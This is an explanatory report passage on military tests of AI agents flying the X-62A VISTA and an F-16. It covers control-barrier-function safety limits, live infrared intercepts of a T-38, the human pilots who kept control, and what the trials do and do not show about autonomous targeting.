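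Engineers tested a smoother way of enforcing limits in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software based on control barrier functions. In the simplest form of the method, a number *h* is positive while the aircraft is within its limits and zero at the edge. The software lets *h* fall only slowly as it nears zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Suppose *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and *α* is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above.

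The X-62A passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying throughout, so the tests did not show how well the limits work with a learned agent, though the same calculation can apply to commands from either. Limits of this kind can keep an aircraft above the ground or inside a test range, but they can't be used to check whether it is chasing the right target, because no simple number measures that.

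The early trials were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, points out that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or the contested conditions a real enemy would create.

The Air Force removed the first of these limitations in April 2026. The agents used live data from an infrared sensor pod to steer the aircraft towards airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they made 27 intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a training jet. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes are only enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11 percent.

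The Air Force ran a second set of trials that month. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that these included an agent from an outside developer and improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within the limits their users set. The team also tried BirdBox, software that helps sensors recognise targets, according to a Defense Blog report relayed by Internetua, a Ukrainian news site.

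In these trials the X-62A came closest to being a weapon with learned target recognition, but people still made the decisions that would matter most in an attack. The test team evidently chose the T-38 as the target and set the limits, and the pilots aboard could take back control. The agents decided how to fly the intercept. No published account mentions an agent telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one or releasing a weapon. The trials therefore provide good evidence about learned flying but almost none about a learned decision to fire.

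In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Programme manager Brigadier General James Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in war.

The X-62A is still a research aircraft. According to Internetua, by October 2026 the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although it had planned to pick only three. The aircraft's upgrade was still unfinished, and the next stage adds a new radar and more computing power. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the Air Force will use the upgraded aircraft to evaluate how AI systems work together and make decisions in real time.

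DARPA expects this work to help pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have nobody aboard to switch off the agent, so the safety record of the X-62A, which flew with two pilots in the cockpit, will not apply to them.
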